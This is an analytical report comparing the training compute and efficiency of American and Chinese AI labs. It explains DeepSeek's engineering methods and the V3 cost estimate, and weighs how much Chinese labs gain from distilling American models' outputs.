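Anthropic's more than tenfold lead over MiniMax and Zhipu was in total budgets, which also cover experiments and serving customers. At the Beijing conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese labs used most of their compute to serve daily demand.

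MiniMax and Zhipu are also small companies, and China as a whole has far more chips than you would guess from their budgets. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly versions with reduced performance, and that Huawei made 200,000 of its own. But dozens of Chinese developers share this supply, so no single lab can use most of it for one model.

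### Putting the two gaps together

Let C be the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, L the lag in years, and G the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. A follower that is L years behind has the effective compute that the leader had L years ago:

follower's effective compute = leader's effective compute / G^L

follower's physical compute = leader's physical compute / C

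Efficiency is effective compute divided by physical compute. Dividing the follower's efficiency by the leader's gives

relative efficiency = C / G^L

Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and a seven-month lead. If compute grows 4× a year and software efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows by a factor of G = 4 × 3 = 12 a year. Over seven months the leader's effective compute grows by 12^(7/12), or about 4.3×, so the follower is about 10 / 4.3 = 2.3 times as efficient as the leader. If software efficiency grows 10× a year instead, G is 40 and the follower is only about 1.2 times as efficient.

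The next table uses Epoch AI's current estimate that frontier training compute grows 5× a year. It keeps C at 10, a round number that fits the better-supported estimates. The last column shows how fast software progress would have to be for the Chinese advantage to disappear.

| Lag | Relative efficiency if software progress is 3× a year | If it is 10× a year | No advantage if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
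| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, Progress Index) | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2,000× |
| 5 months (Kimi K3, preliminary ECI) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 50× |
| 7 months (average since 2023, ECI) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 10× |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 6× |

A lab with a tenth of the compute but equal efficiency would be about ten months behind if software progress is 3× a year, and seven months behind if it is 10×. If a lab with that much less compute is only seven months behind, it is therefore more efficient than the leader at the 3× rate, but only as efficient at the 10× rate.

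The rate of efficiency gains is too uncertain to choose between these readings. Assuming a seven-month lag, Ho's interval of 2× to 50× a year is consistent with anything from a 2.6-fold Chinese efficiency advantage (at 2×) to a 2.5-fold American one (at 50×).

The compute ratio matters at least as much, because relative efficiency is proportional to it. If C is 4, all but one of the Chinese advantages in the 7- and 8-month rows and in the 10× column disappear or become American advantages. If C is 100, every figure is ten times higher. Using total budgets in the formula would not measure the efficiency of final training runs. A Chinese lab that skips experiments because an American lab has already published the results saves much of its budget, but its final training run is no more efficient.

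### Comparing individual models

Comparing two particular models avoids some of the guesswork. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the compute. To compare the labs' efficiency, we divide that elevenfold gap by the software progress OpenAI would have made in that time, which is about 1.7× at 3× a year and 3× at 10× a year. Moonshot then comes out roughly seven or four times as efficient. These figures are higher than most in the table because the compute gap would have been about 24× by January 2026 if leading training runs had kept growing 5× a year after GPT-5. Both figures also depend on a speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute.

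Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are the pair with the best compute data. They came out within two weeks of each other and took almost the same compute. The Chinese model scored five points higher, but the 90% intervals overlap (142.3 to 153.0 for Qwen and 135.3 to 148.0 for gpt-oss). gpt-oss was also far from OpenAI's best work, since the company released GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI may have kept some of its best methods out of gpt-oss because it was giving the model away and competitors could study it.

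### What the ratio leaves out

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that effective compute grows steadily, and that C describes the models whose scores determine the lag. Growth stopped being steady when reasoning models arrived, since a follower that adopts such a method late can fall behind and then catch up suddenly. Capability also depends on more than effective compute, because longer answers raise a model's score without any improvement in its training. If Chinese models write more to reach the same score, the formula overstates their training efficiency.

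Scale-dependent gains have the opposite effect, because a lab with a tenth of the compute gets less out of the same methods. A relative efficiency of 1 would then mean that the smaller lab had better methods or some other help.

The ratio can't separate those two explanations. Chinese labs invent methods, adopt published ones and train on the outputs of American models, and each of these can raise the capability they get from a given amount of compute. A lab with excellent methods of its own could have the same relative efficiency as a lab with ordinary methods and a large collection of Claude's answers. American labs behind the frontier can also adopt published methods and train on stronger models' outputs, so part of any Chinese advantage may come from being behind.

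## What have Chinese labs achieved with limited chips?

Chinese labs have found ways to train and run models with less memory and less time spent waiting for data. DeepSeek has described its methods in the most detail. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, needs a tenth as much memory as its predecessor to keep track of a million-token text. Chip restrictions clearly shaped some of DeepSeek's designs, but there is much less evidence that they led to its most useful inventions.

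The savings in this table are based on DeepSeek's own reports on V3, its main model of 2024, and on V4.

| Method | What it saves | Size of the saving | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory per earlier token | 4.7× and 7.3× less than two other open-weight models | Inference |
| Many small experts | Operations per token | 1.6× and 9.8× fewer than two dense models | Mainly training |
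| 8-bit training | Time and memory | Up to 2× faster multiplication, in theory | Training |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Nearly all of the waiting | Training |
| Expert waves (V4) | Time spent waiting for data | 1.5× to 1.7× faster | Inference |
| GRPO | Memory | Two copies of the model instead of three | Training |
| Hybrid attention (V4) | Operations and memory for very long texts | 73% fewer operations, 90% less memory | Inference |

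Of these methods, only small experts greatly reduce the number of training operations. The others let a lab do more with the chips it has, but they do little to explain why Chinese models score well for their training compute.

### Compressing the model's memory

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token so that it can look back at earlier tokens without repeating calculations. One list, the key, is used to work out how relevant the token is, and the other, the value, holds the information to pass on. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text, and the chips must reread both it and the model's parameters for every new token.

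An ordinary Transformer stores separate keys and values for many attention "heads", each of which captures different relationships between tokens. With multi-head latent attention, the model instead multiplies its representation of each token by a matrix to produce one much shorter list of numbers. It stores only this list and a few extra numbers that record the token's position. Another matrix expands the list into keys and values when the model needs them. Training sets both matrices, so the model learns which information to keep.

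*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, that comes to about 9 gigabytes, compared with 42 for Qwen and 66 for Llama. A provider can use the spare memory to serve more customers at once. The three models also differ in size and number of layers, so latent attention may not account for the whole difference. But Qwen and Llama use grouped-query attention, Google's solution to the same problem, so a model with neither method would need even more memory.

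### Many small experts

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, it picks eight of 256 small expert networks for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. Picking one of 32 experts, each eight times as large, would take the same arithmetic per token but give the model only 32 choices instead of about 400 trillion combinations. Small experts can therefore specialise more narrowly, and the shared expert can learn the processing common to all tokens.

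If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. Training lowers the number when an expert receives too many tokens and raises it when the expert receives too few. The number affects which experts the model picks, but not how much weight their output gets.

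Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek's V3 took 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Much of this saving comes from using a mixture of experts, which Google did years earlier. The comparison doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained by making the experts small.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

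Lower precision can save time and memory in training as well as inference. The multiplications that make up most of training could in theory run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so if one value in a large group is unusually big, scaling the group to fit it can round the small values to zero.

DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affected only its own group. They used groups of 128 for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. They found that their chips lost precision when adding many 8-bit products, so they regularly moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

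In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training, a difference DeepSeek considers normal random variation. On the 2020 scaling curve, a 0.25% higher loss is equivalent to about 5% less compute, which is small compared with the increase in speed. However, the whole run would have sped up by less than 2×, because only the multiplications run twice as fast.

### Sending data while calculating

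V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travelled between servers. This communication took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had done the two in turn, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule pairs two batches of text, one on its forward pass and one on its backward pass. While the chips calculate with one batch, they send and receive data for the other. Training would take about half as long if all the communication happened during calculation without taking computing power away from it. The real gain must have been smaller, because part of each chip has to manage the communication. DeepSeek also reduced the amount of communication by sending each token to at most four of the eight servers.

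For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups. While one group calculates, the next receives its tokens and finished experts send back their results. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with good software that lacked this overlap. It ran up to 1.96 times as fast when quick responses mattered most, such as when a model generates practice answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

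### Reinforcement learning without a second network

In reinforcement learning, the training program has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the prediction with a simple average. The model answers the same question several times (64 in that paper), and the program compares each answer with the rest:

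advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model.

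PPO keeps three copies of the model in memory: the one in training, an older copy that keeps it from drifting too far, and the network that predicts rewards. GRPO needs only the first two. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often generate far more answers per question with GRPO, which uses some of the memory this frees. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that PPO can perform about as well after careful tuning, but considers GRPO more practical for large models "with constrained resources".

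### Reading a million tokens

Latent attention makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the model still stores one entry per token. V4 merges entries, and most of its layers alternate between two ways of doing this.

In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the entries of every four tokens into one. A quick scoring step then picks the entries most relevant to the current token, up to 1,024 in the larger version, V4-Pro. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the resulting entries. A million-token text produces 250,000 entries under compressed sparse attention and about 7,800 under heavily compressed attention. Both kinds of layer keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one.

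DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, an already efficient model that used sparse attention. The saving is much smaller for short texts. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so it probably needs more computing than V3 to answer a short question.

Moonshot and Alibaba have worked on *linear attention*, which replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. A linear-attention layer updates this summary after each token, so producing the next token doesn't take more computation as the text gets longer. The summary can lose details, so Moonshot combined linear attention with ordinary attention in a design it published in October 2025. If three-quarters of a model's layers used linear attention, its cache for a very long text would shrink by nearly three-quarters.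 Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Moonshot's design can handle up to a million tokens while "dramatically reducing compute and memory costs".

Alibaba followed in April 2026 with software for Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. The software, described in *FlashQLA* (2026), combines several steps of the calculation into one program and helps developers split a long text among several chips. Moonshot has also lowered numerical precision further than DeepSeek did for V3, by designing Kimi K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit parameters.

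### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek's best-known claim is that V3 cost less than $6 million to train. The company trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
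| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At $1.50 an hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 386 trillion operations a second per chip. That is only about 20% of the H100's maximum with 8-bit numbers and 39% of its maximum with 16-bit numbers, which is about what Meta achieved for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek therefore didn't need extraordinary engineering to finish in the time it reported. This check assumes that DeepSeek reported the right number of tokens, and Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not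 how much text it was trained on.

DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the total doesn't appear to include the cost of training that model.

Final training runs took 12% of research compute spending at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax. If V3's final run took a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the company spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on research compute to produce the model. DeepSeek may have had far more compute available. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that it owned 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion.

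The $6 million is the cost of one training run, while the billions of dollars it is often compared with are American companies' entire budgets. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that he considers better than V3, cost "a few $10M's to train", which would make V3 several times cheaper.

### Did R1 need a tenth of o1's compute?

Estimates of training compute favour DeepSeek even more when its reasoning model R1 is compared with OpenAI's o1, but they are weak evidence of which company trained its model to reason more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Nearly all of R1's total went into V3, the model it started from, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold ratio is therefore mostly a comparison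 of V3 with GPT-4o.

V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, so DeepSeek should have needed less compute anyway. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, seven months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.9 and leaves DeepSeek with a 5.3-fold advantage. If it improves 10× a year, the advantage is 2.6-fold. GPT-4o also handles images and speech, so OpenAI used some of its compute on abilities that V3 lacks. The result depends most on the guess about OpenAI's compute. If that guess is three times too high, the advantage falls to 1.8-fold at the slower rate of progress and disappears at the faster one.

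### Did chip limits cause these inventions?

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek provide the most direct evidence that chip restrictions influenced the design of the lab's models. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with US rules. Zhao and colleagues describe several of V3's features as responses to this limit. During training, they avoided a common technique that splits each layer's calculations among chips, because it needs fast links. They used DualPipe to run communication and computation at the same time. They also sent each token to at most four servers, a limit they based on the relative speeds of links within and between servers. Their network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000, which they attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

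Chan says efficiency is a much more central part of research at Chinese labs than at American ones, "largely out of necessity", although American labs also work on it, including on low-precision arithmetic. Chan also mentions that Chinese companies have less money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Tighter budgets would give Chinese labs reason to economise even without export controls.

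DeepSeek's main inventions appeared from 2024 onwards, after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. This timing also fits the idea that the restrictions pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but the company was founded only in 2023, so it has no earlier work to compare. Several of its methods also build on work by American companies that had plenty of chips. Google published grouped-query attention, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it. Any company that serves millions of customers wants to save memory, whether or not it is short of chips.

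The evidence is therefore strongest for workarounds such as the four-server limit, which partly made up for a handicap that American labs didn't have. It is weaker for latent attention and V4's hybrid attention, which would help any lab. V4 is a small test, because DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit for that model. Better software may have made the workaround unnecessary, or DeepSeek may have had better chips. Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that the V4 report doesn't say which chips DeepSeek used for training, and that US officials have asserted they were smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a newer generation banned in China.

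Amodei disputes that DeepSeek's savings need a special explanation. He estimates that efficiency improves 4× a year, so a model like V3 should have cost three to four times less than American models trained 9 to 12 months earlier. He also judged V3 to be behind those models by a factor of about two in compute, so a cost of about an eighth of theirs would be on trend. V3 would beat this trend only if the American models had cost more than about $45 million each, which is at the high end of "a few $10M's". However, Amodei runs a competing company, and the factor of two is his own judgement. If V3 were as good as the American models, it would beat the trend as long as they cost more than about $20 million each, which they probably did.

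Even if DeepSeek's savings were on trend, that wouldn't show what caused them. A shortage of chips could have pushed DeepSeek to make improvements that American labs made for other reasons. Amodei's more relevant claim is that DeepSeek wasn't much more constrained by resources than American companies, and that its engineers are simply very talented. He based the comparison of resources on the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had, and he expected the gap to widen. By April 2026, according to McGuire, DeepSeek had admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers.

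Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that V4's efficiency gains keep pace with advances inside closed American labs. If he is right, the gains didn't require a chip shortage. Google's work on the memory problem that V4 addresses gives this view some support, but McGuire names no American equivalent of V4's hybrid attention, and outsiders can't see what closed labs have developed.

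Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese labs are probably "slightly more efficient out of necessity" and that it is misleading to call them much more efficient. The comparisons of capability and compute are consistent with his view, but also with anything from no efficiency advantage to a severalfold one.

DeepSeek's efficiency may also come from its origins in High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning for trading. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's strategies to High-Flyer's experience of getting the most out of its computers. Engineers with that background might have made similar improvements however many chips they had.

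Labs whose access to chips changed suddenly would provide strong evidence of whether scarcity leads to efficiency research. If their researchers began working on ways to save memory or communication soon after losing access, and lost interest after regaining it, scarcity would be the likely reason. Dated internal proposals would be even more useful, especially if they showed which designs a lab had rejected for lack of chips. Comparing Chinese labs with Mistral, which has a modest budget but faces no US ban on advanced chips, could help separate the effect of export controls from the effect of having less money. Records from American labs could show whether those labs had found similar methods earlier and kept them secret.

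Researchers would also have to account for inventions that chip scarcity prevented. Zhao and colleagues say that testing every technique thoroughly on full-size models would have been too expensive, so they did most of their testing on small ones. They could therefore have missed methods that help only at larger scale.

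## How much of Chinese progress comes from training on American models' outputs?

Distillation could explain all of the efficiency advantage that Chinese labs seem to have, but nobody has shown that it does. Experiments suggest that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. How much compute Chinese labs save this way depends on which outputs they collected, how they used them and what they would have done without them, and most of that information is private.

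People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. A US official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who leads a technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the primary factor, and that public information doesn't show how large its role is.

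### The reported campaigns

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms by collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made the same accusation against Alibaba in a letter, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

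| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |

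These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with all four companies and used the campaigns in its February post to argue for controls on chip exports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million or more and warns readers to treat the counts as allegations. The ranking also covers only Claude, so a company near the bottom of the table could have used OpenAI's or Google's models much more.

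Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on American labs' claims by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating agents.

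The documents show that the practice is common and that some companies have automated it. They show less about its effect on the best Chinese models, because the projects Reuters describes are small or specialised. Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

A lab can also train on an American model's outputs without querying the model. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly. Any developer that trains on recent web pages, including American developers, has the same problem.

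Some analysts look for evidence in the models' writing by finding the words and phrases each model overuses and drawing a family tree from the similarities. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Anson Ho of Epoch AI mentions this evidence but isn't sure how much weight to give it. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude, which Nathan Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. At most, these clues show which model's outputs a lab used, not how much they improved the lab's own model.

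### From exchanges to training text

Comparing the campaigns with known training datasets requires converting exchanges into tokens. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Ho assumes 10,000 and rounds MiniMax's count down to 10 million exchanges, which gives 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone. The next table applies Lambert's range to each company and includes some datasets for comparison.

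| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Examples used to distil R1 into smaller models | 4.3 billion |
| Olmo 3's training examples | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude | 290 to 720 billion |
| Pre-training text for DeepSeek-V3 | 14,800 billion |

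The R1 figure comes from DeepSeek's count of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, the successor to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. He thinks ten times as many examples as Olmo 3 had would be reasonable, so the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. By the same reasoning, he expected DeepSeek's campaign to have a negligible effect on V4.

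The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, considers these volumes more significant. Its 2026 paper, *Adversarial Distillation*, argues that even if the three companies named in February had shared the tokens equally, each would have received orders of magnitude more than R1's whole set of examples. But an equal share would be about 50 to 130 billion tokens, or 12 to 31 times DeepSeek's own count for R1, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's was probably smaller than the R1 set.

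The totals probably overstate how much text the companies could train on. In agent tasks, a program often sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so a simple count can include the same words many times. Lambert says most distillation uses a model to clean and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. But the counts cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected and disclosed.

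Volume is a crude measure of how much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs. Lambert points out that researchers have often seen training on those outputs make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. But DeepSeek got strong results from the 4.3 billion tokens in its R1 set.

### What distillation can do

DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several open-weight models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning. Ho's essay says the models also learned from the probabilities R1 assigned to every possible next token, but DeepSeek describes training on text alone. This makes the experiment more relevant to the dispute, since customers of American companies can get only text. However, the training text included R1's complete reasoning, which American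 companies try to withhold.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
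| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored six times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but no higher in science. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by several times on GPQA. Distillation therefore saves a lab far more compute when it needs one narrow skill than when it wants a good general model. The scores also fall as the students get smaller, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

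DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning could replace the teacher model. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, generating 512 answers per step, or over five million in total. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version's 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of this size, distillation worked better and took less compute than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

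For broader abilities, Ho relies on *Olmo 3*, in which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. An updated version beat Qwen3 on seven of 16 tests and lost on nine. It did much better at following precise instructions (68% against 37% on one test) and worse on GPQA (58% against 67%).

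For models of the same size, training on one-sixth of the tokens takes about one-sixth of the compute. Ho treats 6× as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because the Olmo team also improved its data and methods in other ways. But if Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on other models' outputs, the comparison leaves out part of the gain, which could then exceed 6×.

OpenAI's "mini" models offer another rough check. Based on their speed, Ho thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge. DistilBERT's 33-fold saving is a poor guide to what a lab can save on a chatbot today, because it is an older example from a much simpler kind of model.

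Ho concludes that distillation probably lets a lab with little compute come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but not ten times less. He calls the evidence "shoddy", and the examples do measure different things: one measures savings in training data and another savings in parameters. None of the examples is a leading Chinese model.

### How many months a saving is worth

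We can convert Ho's estimate into months with the quantities used earlier to compare Chinese and American efficiency. If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of S, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the saving shortens the lag by

months saved = 12 × ln(S) / ln(G)

If training compute grows 5× a year, G is 15 when software progress is 3× a year and 50 when it is 10×.

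| Saving from distillation | Months saved if software progress is 3× a year | Months saved if it is 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2× | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3× | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 5× | 7.1 | 4.9 |

If training on American models' outputs gives a lab a 3× saving, a lab that is now seven months behind would be 10 to 12 months behind without those outputs, assuming it found nothing to replace them. A saving of that size would also account for the whole two- or threefold efficiency advantage that Chinese labs appear to have, so none of it would come from their own engineering.

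That is close to the strongest claim that can be made from the numbers. They are just as consistent with a 1.3× saving from distillation and a larger contribution from Chinese methods. The 3× figure is also right only if results from small student models apply to models such as Kimi K3, for which the lab did its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The saving on such a model could be much smaller.

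### Why the effect may be small

Lambert and Beren Millidge argue that people exaggerate the importance of distillation. Both have worked at labs that train on other models' outputs, so they know the practice firsthand but also have a reason to defend it.

Their main argument is that distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that a lab might use around a million questions with good answers to teach a model the basic form of reasoning. The lab then has to create and filter more examples and train the model extensively with reinforcement learning. As labs have expanded that later stage, the share of final performance that comes from distillation has shrunk, and Lambert expects it to keep shrinking.

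Reinforcement learning requires attempts by the model being trained. An answer from Claude may contain steps that this model would almost never write, and it doesn't show which of the model's own habits cause mistakes. Generating the attempts also takes most of the compute in this kind of training, according to Interconnects, and a lab still needs that compute if it collects another model's outputs.

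A good start can still make the practice far more productive. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Otherwise, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%. In a June 2026 essay, Millidge accepts that a model needs some early success, but says getting it is rarely the main obstacle. A lab can have the model make many attempts, keep the correct ones and train on those, although this uses more compute. He considers it harder to build varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check the answers.

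The best evidence for this view is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from the V3 base model without worked examples, rewarding it only for correct answers in the required format. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. But R1-Zero mixed languages and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek fixed most of this with further training and with examples based on R1-Zero's answers, which people and V3 rewrote.

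One objection is that V3's training data from the web already included text from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek tried to rule this out by repeating the experiment with a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. So a model can learn to reason better without training on a reasoning model's outputs. However, its score was far below R1-Zero's 78%, and its original training data could still have included text from earlier American models.

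Lambert also doubts that the strongest American models are always the best teachers. A smaller, unexpected model often works better, and the teams behind Olmo 3 and another open project struggled to switch to stronger ones. Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. But MiniMax does seem to have valued newer models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

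### Why the effect may be larger

CNAS argues that American models help at every stage of training. They can write training text, show their reasoning, clean up data and grade another model's answers. Each improvement makes the next stage more productive, because a model that can solve harder problems learns more from practice. Chinese developers can therefore make larger gains at each step than they would on their own. Other Chinese labs can then distil from the improved model, especially if its parameters are public. SCSP emphasises that a student model keeps what it has learned after its developer loses access to the teacher model.

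Using American models as graders is the most direct challenge to Lambert's argument, because it makes them part of reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to an equation, but only a capable model can judge whether another model has successfully rewritten a large piece of software. Lambert replies that such graders are unreliable and that labs can't afford to use the strongest models this way. The figures for DeepSeek support him, since training R1-Zero involved about 5.3 million attempts, roughly 35 times the number of exchanges DeepSeek reportedly had with Claude. But DeepSeek could have used a small number of Claude's grades to train its own grader, a possibility Lambert also raises.

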